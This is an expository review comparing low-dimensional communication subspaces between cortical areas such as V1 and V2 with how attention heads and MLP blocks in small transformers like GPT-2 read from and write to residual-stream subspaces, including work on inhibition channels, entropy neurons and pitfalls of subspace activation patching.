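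Activity within a region can also compete with signals between regions. In the simplest version of the model, which has no outside input, a signal persists only if it regenerates itself in a loop, either inside one region or through another region and back. As activity grows, neurons approach their maximum rates and their gain falls, until the gain multiplied by the strength of the stronger loop equals 1. Suppose a region's internal loop has a strength of 2 and its loop through other regions has a strength of 1.5. The internal signal settles where the gain is 1/2. A signal sent through another region then returns at no more than 75% of its original size (1.5 × 1/2), so it dies out. The region remains active but no longer passes signals between other regions. If the loop strengths were reversed, the internal signal would die out instead.

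Random connections within a region can also block signals. An isolated region becomes chaotic when the strength of these connections exceeds 1. When the region is part of the network, signals from other regions can suppress the chaos at strengths somewhat above 1. At higher strengths, the chaos coexists with weakened signals, and at still higher strengths the region transmits no signals. Its links to other regions stay the same throughout, so a researcher who saw communication fail could wrongly conclude that those links had weakened.

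The model is greatly simplified. Its neurons can have negative firing rates and can both excite and inhibit their targets. The connections between regions have no random component, and adding one would let high-dimensional fluctuations spread between regions.

### Few intermediaries or structured synapses

Low rank could come from an anatomical bottleneck. If every signal between two regions had to pass through two intermediate neurons that summed their inputs, the map would have a rank of at most 2. Clark and Beiran suggest that loops through the thalamus could work this way between cortical areas. Low rank could also come from what they call an effective bottleneck, where many neurons project directly to the target but their weights are combinations of only a few patterns. For example, if all the synapses had the same strength, every target neuron would receive the same sum, so even a million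 synapses would transmit only one dimension.

The direct projection from V1 to V2 is too dense to be a bottleneck of a few cells. In Semedo's simulations, having few projecting cells did not by itself lower the number of predictive dimensions, so a low rank in this projection would have to come from its connection weights.

Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides, could produce such weights. If source activity of (2, 1) repeatedly coincides with target activity of (3, 1), the first target neuron's weights grow by 6 and 3 units and the second's by 2 and 1. These changes form a rank-one table. However, each new pair of patterns can add a dimension, so Hebbian learning alone would not keep the weights low-rank in an area that learned hundreds of unrelated pairs. In the attention heads of a language model, by contrast, designers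 fix the maximum rank in advance.

A wiring diagram could provide evidence against low-rank connections. If a singular value decomposition of the V1–V2 synapses gave dozens of channels with similar gains, the small number of predictive dimensions would need another explanation. Clark and Beiran propose fitting low-rank matrices to the wiring diagrams that now exist for flies and for parts of the mammalian cortex. They used low-rank connections partly for simplicity and note that these are "not the only explanation" for communication subspaces.

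### A source that varies in few directions

A full-rank connection can look low-rank if the source's activity varies little along most of its dimensions. Suppose three source neurons each drive their own target neuron with a weight of 1, so the connection has rank 3. The source neurons mostly rise and fall together, with a variance of 9 along that shared direction and 0.1 along each of the two directions orthogonal to it. Each target neuron also has noise with a variance of 10. The total target variance is then 39.2, and the best models of ranks 1, 2 and 3 explain 23.0%, 23.2% and 23.5% of it. With a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, Semedo's rule would select rank 1.

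In general, the covariance between the two populations is ΣW, the source's covariance Σ multiplied by the weights W. Its rank cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so finding two dimensions with a regression does not show whether Σ or W set the limit.

Semedo's control rules out the simplest form of this explanation. After Semedo removed the directions of V1 activity used to predict V2, the remaining activity still predicted other V1 neurons, so V1 activity varied in more directions than the V2 prediction used. A full-rank connection would have to transmit these remaining fluctuations too weakly for the regression to detect.

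The variety of V1 activity still seems to limit how many V1 dimensions predict V2. When Semedo pooled eight orientations, the number rose from 2.2 to 5.2, so 2.2 is probably not the rank of the connection. To distinguish low-rank wiring from a lack of variety in V1, an experimenter could make V1 activity vary in more directions, with richer images or direct stimulation. A low-rank connection would cap the number of predictive dimensions, however varied V1 activity became. If the number kept rising, and the new V1 patterns affected V2 as strongly as the old ones, that would count against low-rank wiring. If it levelled off while V1 kept adding dimensions of similar variance, a lack of variety in V1 could not explain the limit.

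### Activity inside the areas

In both explanations so far, the target area only receives activity, but cortical areas also generate their own. Olivia Gozel and Brent Doiron simulated a sending and a receiving network of spiking neurons in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*. Inhibition normally balances excitation in each network and keeps the neurons' fluctuations nearly independent. Gozel and Doiron upset this balance in one network at a time by making inhibition reach further or decay more slowly, without changing the connections between the networks.

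With broader inhibition in the receiver, the average correlation between pairs of neurons was 0.066 in the receiver and 0.0045 in the sender. With broader inhibition in the sender, the averages were 0.084 in the sender and 0.087 in the receiver. Coordinated activity therefore spread from the sender to the receiver but not in the other direction.

The best rank for the regression also changed, falling as inhibition broadened in the receiver and rising as it broadened in the sender. Slower inhibition had similar effects. With 50 sampled neurons per network, the ranks ranged from roughly 10 to 24, far above those found in monkeys, so the simulations are more informative about what changes the rank than about why it is so low in recordings.

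Gozel and Doiron then compared two cases in which the sender and receiver had similar dimensionality. Linear prediction was worse when the receiver generated different patterns of its own than when only the sender generated coordinated patterns. Canonical correlations between the networks' shared fluctuations were also lower, whether the researchers sampled neurons from a small patch or a large one. Similar dimensionality was therefore not enough for good prediction, because the fluctuations also had to be aligned.

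Two areas can thus interact strongly even when a linear model predicts one poorly from the other. Suppose the receiver's activity is y = s × x, where x is the source activity and s is an internal state of the receiver that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, independently of the source. When x is 2, y is equally likely to be 2 or −2. Because x and y are uncorrelated, a linear regression explains none of the variance in y, yet silencing the source would silence the receiver. A model whose weights depended on s would recover the relation, but only if the researchers could measure s.

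An experimenter could test this explanation in an animal by measuring how well V1 activity predicts V2 activity, and how much silencing V1 affects V2, while the complexity of V2's own activity varies. If the effect of silencing always fell when prediction accuracy fell, that would count against Gozel and Doiron's account, because weak prediction would then be a reasonable sign of weak interaction.

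### Normalisation

Local circuits also adjust how strongly each neuron responds. In divisive normalisation, a common description of cortical responses, the activity of a neuron's neighbours scales down its response:

rᵢ = zᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ zⱼ²).

Here zᵢ is the input to neuron i, the sum runs over all the neurons in the pool, including i, and σ sets how strong the inputs must be before responses level off. With σ = 1, a neuron with an input of 1 has a response of 0.5 when it is the only active one. When a neuron with an input of 3 is also active, the weaker neuron's response drops to 1/11, or 0.09, while the stronger neuron's response drops only from 0.90 to 0.82. Normalisation therefore suppresses weakly driven neurons much more than strongly driven ones.

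In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026), Asit Pal and colleagues built normalisation into a model of V1 and V2. Each area has 72 principal neurons with different preferred orientations and three other groups of cells that regulate them. V2 sends feedback to V1. They calculated how small random fluctuations around the steady response covary, then applied reduced-rank regression to these covariances. With 30 neurons in each sample, predicting V2 from V1 took fewer dimensions than predicting other V1 neurons, as in Semedo's recordings.

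The number of communication dimensions depends on the covariance between source and target, C, and the source's own covariance, Σ. The least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹C, and the predicted target activity has covariance CᵀΣ⁻¹C. This matrix has the same rank as C because Σ is invertible in the model. Many of its dimensions are negligible, so Pal and colleagues count only those needed to come within a small tolerance of the best prediction.

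Normalisation lowers the number of dimensions because weakly driven neurons contribute little to the covariance between the areas, so activity varies in fewer directions. Natural images and visual noise drive more of the neurons than a grating does and give more dimensions, in line with the higher counts for longer movie clips in Semedo's monkey. Connecting every V1 neuron to every V2 neuron also raises the number. But the number is already fairly low without normalisation, so even in the model normalisation is only part of the explanation.

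The theory could be tested by weakening normalisation in an animal. Pal and colleagues suggest manipulating two types of inhibitory neuron that they think carry the normalisation signal. If this weakened normalisation but did not increase the number of V1 dimensions that predict V2, the result would count against the theory.

### Feedback without extra dimensions

In the model, strengthening feedback from V2 improves prediction between the areas and leaves the number of dimensions almost unchanged. The table compares this with strengthening V1's input from the thalamus or V2's input from V1. The gamma peak is a peak in the strength of rhythmic activity at about 40 to 60 cycles per second (Hz).

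| What increases | Prediction from V1 to V2 | Prediction within V1 | Gamma peak at high contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback gain | Improves | Worsens | Higher frequency, broader |
| V1 input gain | Worsens | Worsens | Higher frequency, narrower |
| V2 input gain | Improves | About the same | Higher frequency, broader and lower |

In the recordings by Srinath and colleagues, attention improved prediction between areas but not within them, and the number of dimensions stayed about the same. Stronger feedback or stronger input to the higher area could explain this. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether prediction within the lower area fell or stayed constant.

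Pal and colleagues also built a version in which V1 exchanges signals with both V4 and V5, a motion area also known as MT. V4 and V5 differed only in the strength of their feedback. V1 activity better predicted activity in whichever area sent the stronger feedback, so an area could influence the signals it receives from V1 by changing its feedback. The gating model of rat auditory cortex also selects signals by changing gain, but there the gain changes determine which feature enters a fixed subspace.

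The model circuit is stable only for feedback gains from 0 to 1.1, and the standard value is 1. Increasing feedback in the model therefore mostly means restoring feedback that the researchers had reduced, and the model provides little information about feedback well above the normal level. Cooling or silencing V2 to different degrees would test this part of the theory. A clear change in the number of shared dimensions would count against it, provided V2 stayed active enough to measure.

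### What the reviewers questioned

In an assessment published with the August 2026 version of the theory, the journal eLife called the work important and the evidence solid. It also noted that the comparisons with data were only qualitative, and that the calculations relied on a linear approximation that nobody had checked against simulations of the full circuit.

The November 2026 version largely answers the second reservation. Pal and colleagues simulated the full nonlinear circuit at nine contrast levels, with 100 trials of 16 seconds at each. The simulated values typically differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.02, both for the normalised strength of the V1 rhythm and for its coherence with V2. The approximation was less accurate with stronger noise, especially at low contrast.

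They also fitted 32 parameters to rhythms recorded in monkeys and obtained a close match. But they fitted the strength of the rhythms and their coherence separately, which gave two sets of parameters. They did not fit the communication subspaces, which have still been compared with data only qualitatively.

The individual reviewers raised further problems, some of which remain. The model's cells have a time constant of 1 millisecond, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistically short for single neurons. A time constant of 10 milliseconds would lower the gamma peaks to about 4 to 6 Hz. A model neuron can excite some cells and inhibit others, whereas real neurons generally do one or the other. In the model, feedback arrives instantly, but real feedback takes several milliseconds, and this delay could change the rhythms.

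### Coherence and communication subspaces

The theory also connects communication subspaces with communication through coherence, which holds that rhythms control when an area is receptive. A 40 Hz rhythm repeats every 25 milliseconds. If a target neuron's sensitivity varies between 0.5 and 1.5 over that cycle, spikes arriving at the peak have three times the effect of spikes arriving 12.5 milliseconds later. A target with two competing sources would mostly follow the one whose spikes arrive near the peaks. The brain could then switch which source the target follows by shifting the timing of a rhythm, without changing any synapses.

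Coherence measures how consistently two signals are related at a given frequency. In the model, V1 and V2 are most coherent at about 20 Hz for faint gratings and at about 40 Hz for stronger ones. V1 activity also predicts V2 activity best at these frequencies, and the prediction uses the fewest dimensions there.

Part of this agreement is automatic, as Pal and colleagues point out, because they calculate coherence and prediction from the same matrix of covariances between all neurons at each frequency. Both must be high at frequencies where the areas are strongly related. The drop in dimensionality is more informative because it depends on the circuit. Without normalisation, the link between coherence and dimensionality disappears.

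The theory therefore links the two measurements better than the two mechanisms. It treats the activity as small fluctuations around a steady state, which makes the system linear, so an extra V1 spike has the same effect on V2 whenever it arrives. Communication through coherence requires that effect to depend on the phase of V2's rhythm. The theory produces coherence without the phase dependence that is supposed to make coherence useful, which fits the view that coherence is a result of communication. Stimulating V1's fibres at different phases of V2's rhythm would test for this dependence directly. Finding that V2's response didn't vary with phase would count against communication through coherence.

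Pal and colleagues propose looking for the drop in dimensionality in simultaneous V1 and V2 recordings. But their method could miss delayed signals because it uses only the zero-lag part of the relation at each frequency. For a single pair of neurons, it captures a fraction cos²φ of the coherence, where φ is the phase lag. A 3-millisecond lag, like the one Semedo and colleagues found in an example session, is 43 degrees at 40 Hz, which leaves 53% of the coherence, and 86 degrees at 80 Hz, which leaves less than 1%. Combining neurons with different lags could recover some of the loss, but a failure to find the predicted pattern at high frequencies would be hard to interpret without correcting for the delay.

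### Brief bursts in shifting places

Gamma activity on single trials comes in short, irregular bursts, which fits poorly with the idea that a steady rhythm coordinates two areas. In *Distributed and dynamical communication*, Ni, Harris and Gong propose that the bursts themselves briefly enable communication. They simulated two connected areas of spiking neurons, each with a patch of intense firing that lingers in one place and then jumps to another. When the two patches reach matching positions, the areas excite each other and their bursts briefly synchronise.

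During these shared bursts, three dimensions of activity in the lower area predicted activity in the higher area about as well as the full activity did. Prediction was much worse when both areas were quiet at that position. Gamma synchrony, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 during shared bursts and 0.10 during shared quiet periods. Each communication subspace lasted only about 30 milliseconds. The patches could then meet elsewhere and link different neurons, although the connections stayed the same. The effects of silencing LM on mouse V1 shift on a similar timescale.

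With two stimuli, the patches mostly alternated between the two locations. Bursts for the two stimuli tended to occur half a cycle apart in a slower rhythm of about 3 Hz. The model areas could therefore exchange signals about each stimulus at a different time and avoid mixing them.

Ni, Harris and Gong looked for the same features in recordings from V1 and LM of nine mice that saw full-screen flashes. They used the 20 most active neurons in each area. Activity in one area predicted the other better during bursts than between them, and three dimensions gave 91% of the best predictive performance. Gamma synchrony was higher after flashes (0.21) than in spontaneous activity (0.11).

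The recordings agree with the model but are a weak test of its main claim. A flash drives both areas at once, which could raise synchrony without any communication between them. The researchers also smoothed the spikes over 100 milliseconds before the regression, so the analysis could not detect the model's subspaces, which form and dissolve within 30 milliseconds. The probes sampled too few positions to follow a patch of activity across the cortex.

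A better test would record many positions in both areas and fit the regression in windows of about 20 milliseconds, as in the simulations. The account would fail if V1 activity predicted LM activity equally well inside and outside shared bursts when firing rates were similar, or if the prediction depended on the same neurons wherever the bursts occurred. Firing rates matter because nearly silent neurons are hard to predict whether or not the areas are communicating.

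## How transformer layers and attention heads read from and write to subspaces

Neuroscientists have to estimate the connections between two cortical areas from recorded activity. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, researchers can inspect the connections directly. The connections are tables of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers can use the weights to calculate which activity patterns affect a given part of the model and which patterns that part can produce.

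Most of the examples below come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers have studied its internal workings in unusual detail.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. GPT-2 small has 50,257 possible tokens, and each embedding has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately.

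Each block computes an output of 768 numbers and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

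Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and the embedding sets it to (1, 0, 2). One block adds (0, 3, 0), which gives (1, 3, 2), and the next adds (1, 0, −2), which gives (2, 3, 0). The second block has deleted what the embedding put in the third dimension. A contribution stays in the stream until the end unless a later block deletes it in this way. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete earlier contributions, perhaps because space in the stream is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLP blocks typically contain, in total, 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

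The individual axes of the stream have no special meaning. Rotating the stream and all the weights connected to it in the same way would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions and subspaces instead of examining the 768 numbers one by one.

An MLP block multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get the activity of 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get back to 768 numbers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for each possible token. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely (e³).

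### Why an attention head has low rank

Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) each turn the 768 numbers of the stream into 64, the head dimension, and the output matrix W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768.

To update position i, a head does the following:

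1. It calculates a query, W_Q xᵢ, from the stream at position i, and a key, W_K xⱼ, from the stream at every position j up to and including i.
2. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
3. It calculates a value, W_V xⱼ, at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the stream at position i.

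Leaving out constants, one can write the score and the output as

score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ.

A head's weight matrices enter its computation only as two products. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what it copies and writes. Both are 768 × 768 matrices, but each can have rank at most 64. W_V reduces the stream to 64 numbers, and W_O cannot recover what that step discards, so the OV matrix passes on at most 64 independent patterns. The QK matrix has the same limit because the query and key each contain only 64 numbers.

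The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to 768, so at least 704 dimensions of the stream have no effect on what a head copies. A head with a head dimension of 1 and value weights of (1, 1, 0) would compute the same value, 8, for tokens with vectors (5, 3, 2) and (4, 4, 7), just as neuron A in the first section received the same input from both vectors. If the head's output weights were (0, 0, 2), it would add (0, 0, 16) to the stream after giving all its attention to either token.

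The query and key projections also each discard at least 704 dimensions, though not necessarily the same ones, so a direction that doesn't affect what a head copies can still affect where it attends.

The limit applies only to single heads. A layer's twelve heads have 64 dimensions each, or 768 in total, so together they can read every dimension of the stream if their value inputs don't overlap. The MLP block that follows has 3,072 hidden units and can respond to all 768 dimensions by itself.

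### How one head's output reaches another

When an earlier head adds W_O¹z to the stream, a later head's value vector changes by W_V²W_O¹z. The 64 × 64 matrix W_V²W_O¹ acts as a direct connection between the two heads, even if they are many layers apart. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. If the earlier head writes only to directions that the later head doesn't read, the product is zero and the heads don't interact directly.

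An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, which they call kinds of composition.

| Kind | Weights that pick up the earlier output | What changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | W_Q | What the current position matches |
| Key composition | W_K | Which queries a token matches |
| Value composition | W_V | What the head copies |

Induction heads depend on key composition. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head helps predict "Potter". A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Potter" carries a record of "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies "Potter".

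The composition score from 2021 was an attempt to find such pairs from the weights alone:

CS = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the later head's QK or OV matrix, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. When both matrices have rank one, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes to and the direction the later head reads from. An earlier head that writes along (0, 0, 1) scores 0.71 with a later head that reads along (0, 1, 1), and 0 with one that reads along (1, 1, 0). In a model with only two attention layers, the score was high for pairs made up of a previous-token head and an induction head.

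### Channels of one or two dimensions

The score worked poorly in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

Those earlier experiments used sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has appeared twice and affects four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 through value composition. The inhibition heads act through query composition to reduce a layer 9 mover head's attention to "John". The mover head then copies "Mary" to the output.

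The raw composition score can easily miss a narrow channel. Suppose two heads use all 64 of their dimensions with equal gain and share exactly one dimension, while the others point in random directions. Their score is 0.039, compared with 0.036 for two unrelated heads. Real heads have uneven gains, which can easily shift the score by more than this difference.

Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one parts, each with its own gain. They then calculated the composition score between single parts of one head and the whole matrix of another. In the example, the shared part now scores 0.125 and an unrelated part still scores about 0.036, so the channel is easy to see.

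The real heads showed the same contrast. One part of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a composition score with mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for the parts of head 8.6. Each of the other inhibition heads also had a dominant part. Value composition between duplicate-token head 3.0 and the inhibition heads used two parts. The channels thus had one or two dimensions, although each head could have used 64.

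High composition in the weights only shows that a signal could pass between heads. To test whether one does, the researchers set the gain of a single part to zero and measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the dominant part of one inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, though for head 7.3 it had little effect. A small drop is expected when several heads carry the same signal and only one loses it.

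In another test, each inhibition head kept only its dominant part for composition. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four of the 256 parts preserved almost half of it. When each head instead kept the part with the largest gain, the score was 0.04, so a head's strongest output direction is a poor guide to what the mover head receives.

A rank-one part can only write along a line, so its signal is a single number that researchers can set by hand. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with various multiples of its channel direction in 200 sentences, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. Moving one way along the line suppressed attention to the first name, and moving the other way suppressed attention to the second. This held whichever name came first, so the channel carries the name's position, not the name itself. On ordinary text, the inhibition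 heads were most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating something.

These channels also appear in Pythia-160M, a model from another developer that is similar in size to GPT-2. There, an inhibition head again communicated with a mover head mainly through a single part.

### A crowded index for list items

If the inhibition channel marks positions, it might also limit how many positions the model can distinguish. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a shopping task, using 250 prompts for each list length. Each prompt lists 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to name the last object whether or not it is correct.

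With more than two objects, changing one inhibition part could direct the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers then varied three parts together, one from each of three inhibition heads. They tried 21 values for each part, for 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object received the most attention at each point in this three-dimensional space.

The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The first and last objects had large regions, and each added object took a wedge between them. At about nine or ten objects, the wedges became so small that they fragmented.

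Placing the three parts in the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experimenter has to know the answer to choose the region, so this isn't a practical repair, but it shows that the subspace can represent more positions than the model normally uses. Even with this intervention, accuracy fell as the lists grew, which supports the idea that the space becomes crowded.

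Larger models of up to 6.9 billion parameters also do worse with longer lists, though their accuracy falls more slowly. Nobody has shown that they use the same three-dimensional index, and they could use a larger one or a different method.

### Matches that need many dimensions

The same analysis failed for key composition. Merullo and colleagues compared the parts of previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5 and found that no single part dominated.

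A likely reason is that an induction head has to match a token's identity. One number can distinguish the first name from the second, but distinguishing "Harry" from thousands of other tokens takes many. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer model small enough to show this completely, with one head per layer, no MLP blocks, 32 possible tokens and 32 positions.

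Only four subspaces of the model's residual stream were ever active. One held the embeddings of tokens and positions. The first head copied these into a second subspace, and the second head copied them into a third. The fourth held whatever the second head copied from the first head's output. The second head's QK matrix mostly matched each token with its own copy in the subspace that the first head wrote to. Although the heads used few subspaces, each subspace had 64 dimensions, one for every token and every position, so their communication was not low-dimensional.

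Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of the model, the weights can change along only 19 directions during training if they all start at zero and the data have no preferred direction. In experiments, three of these directions accounted for the induction head. These are directions in the space of possible weights, not dimensions of activity in the stream, so this result is distinct from the previous one.

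Work on larger models also suggests that attention needs several dimensions to choose a position. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained replacements for the attention blocks of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The replacements have thousands of small units in each layer, each of which reads its value from one direction and writes to one direction. Performance dropped when the researchers reduced the dimension of the queries and keys, especially below that of the original heads.

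### Measuring the overlap of whole subspaces

Splitting a head into parts works for narrow channels. To compare heads that may share many dimensions, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore the gains and ask how far two subspaces point the same way. They find the pair of directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. They then find the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and continue until they have 64 angles. The projection kernel is

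PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. If two subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise orthogonal, it is 10.

Random subspaces also overlap. A random direction in 768 dimensions keeps on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length when projected onto a 64-dimensional subspace. Summing over the 64 directions of a second subspace gives an expected overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3. An overlap of 5 between two heads is therefore about what chance would produce. It is not evidence that the heads are connected, and it does not mean that they share five dimensions.

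In GPT-2 small, the kernel was high between induction heads and several previous-token heads, including 4.11. The rank-one analysis found no dominant part in this kind of connection. A broad overlap would explain both results.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the kernel by ranking all pairs of heads in different layers and checking whether the top pairs contained heads with known functions. Of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, 36 had such functions, so a random ranking should score about 0.25 on their scale, where 1 is perfect. The kernel averaged 0.395 over the three kinds of composition, compared with 0.265 for the composition score. The kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 against 0.190). However, three other similarity measures outperformed it for value composition in GPT-2 small.

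Because the kernel ignores gains, a direction that hardly affects a head counts as much as one that dominates it. The kernel also leaves out MLP blocks and normalisation. Many recent models have several heads share key and value weights, which makes comparisons between individual heads less informative. The largest model tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

Head 4.7 stood out in the ranking because it overlapped strongly with many heads before and after it. It attends mainly to its own position and may relay information within that position, but the residual stream already carries that information forward, so what the head adds is unclear.

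### Functions that several heads share

A head is a convenient unit because its matrices have a fixed size, but training may spread a single behaviour over several heads. In the replacement model by He and colleagues, about 25% of the small units corresponded to behaviour that was spread this way in the original model.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) by splitting the weights themselves. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of rank-one parts that can extend across all the heads in a layer. They trained these parts so that the model needs only a few for any given text and any combination of the others can be removed without changing the output much, whereas singular value decomposition chooses parts by their gain. During training, they also searched for the combination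 whose removal did the most damage, which made this requirement harder to meet.

In the second layer, one query part and one key part were active on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). Together they directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them.

These heads attended to similar positions but did not copy the same information. The subspaces they read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the subspaces they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that splitting the copying across heads lets the layer copy more of the previous token than one head could, since the head dimension limits how much each head can copy. They describe the overlap evidence as weak because the values are close to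 the random level.

The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the parts it marks as necessary for each token, the model performs about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search than the one used in training still finds damaging combinations that make the output collapse. The removal experiment supports shared attention behaviour more strongly than the list of parts supports a full account of the model.

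### Activity that later components ignore

A transformer has private activity in the sense used for cortex, and in some places the sizes of the weight matrices give its number of dimensions. Directions that a head does not read are private only relative to that head, since another head or an MLP block may read them.

The hidden units of an MLP block can affect the rest of the model only through the output matrix, which turns 3,072 hidden activities into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity therefore have no effect outside the block. As in cortex, the existence of such dimensions doesn't show that they have a function.

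The unembedding matrix has no such bottleneck, because it expands 768 numbers to 50,257, so it could use every dimension of the stream. In GPT-2 small, however, the matrix barely reads from about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Its singular values drop close to zero around number 755. They call the resulting subspace, which forms during training, an effective null space.

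A few MLP neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely into this space. Their output weights are large, which is surprising because training penalises large weights and normally shrinks those that serve no purpose. The neurons act through the normalisation before the unembedding, which subtracts the average of the stream's 768 numbers from each number and divides the results by the standard deviation. Adding a large vector in an unread direction increases the standard deviation and so shrinks the components that the unembedding reads.

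Suppose the top two tokens have logits of 6 and 3. Between these two, the first has a probability of 95%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 3 and 1.5, and the probability falls to 82%. The prediction stays the same, but the model is less confident in it.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity over 25,600 tokens and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated this while holding the normalisation factor constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, in models up to the size of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

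These neurons have an effect, although one would infer almost none from their weights alone. Activity in a linear null space can still matter if it sets a gain, as preparatory activity seemed to do in the monkeys that tracked moving targets with their eyes. The virtual weights between heads can be misleading too, because GPT-2 also normalises the residual stream before every block. A large enough contribution in a direction that a head ignores will weaken all the signals the head receives.

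### Directions that only an intervention activates

Researchers often use activation patching to test what a subspace does. They run the model on one text, save some of its internal activity, and insert that activity while the model processes another text. If the output changes as though the first text had been the input, they conclude that the inserted activity carries the relevant information. In the subspace version, they replace only the component along a chosen direction, which they often find by training it to produce the desired change.

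In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a direction can change the output without being part of the model's normal computation. It can combine a "disconnected" direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with an unrelated "dormant" direction, which would affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the input.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with activities (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so only the third normally carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 3 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden activity changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This is the correct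 output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit. The patch works because the difference in the disconnected unit moves the dormant unit to 1, when it is normally 0 for every input.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on the choice of axes in a network this small. A suitable rotation of the hidden units makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. They consider the distinction more meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block's hidden units and the residual stream.

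They looked for the problem in GPT-2 small by patching between versions of the John and Mary sentences with the two names in opposite order. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to this task. In the table, 0% means the patch left the model's preference for the correct name unchanged, and 100% means it removed the preference. Values above 100% mean the model on average preferred the wrong name.

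| Activity replaced | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP block | −8% |
| One trained direction in the hidden units | 46.7% |
| That direction without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| Only the part the output matrix ignores | 0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

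Removing the component of the MLP direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the direction's effect, though it should make no difference if the direction really carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues found better support for the direction in the residual stream, which lies on the known path between the inhibition and mover heads. They recommend checking directions with this removal test, and argue that patches in the residual stream are less likely to produce such misleading effects.

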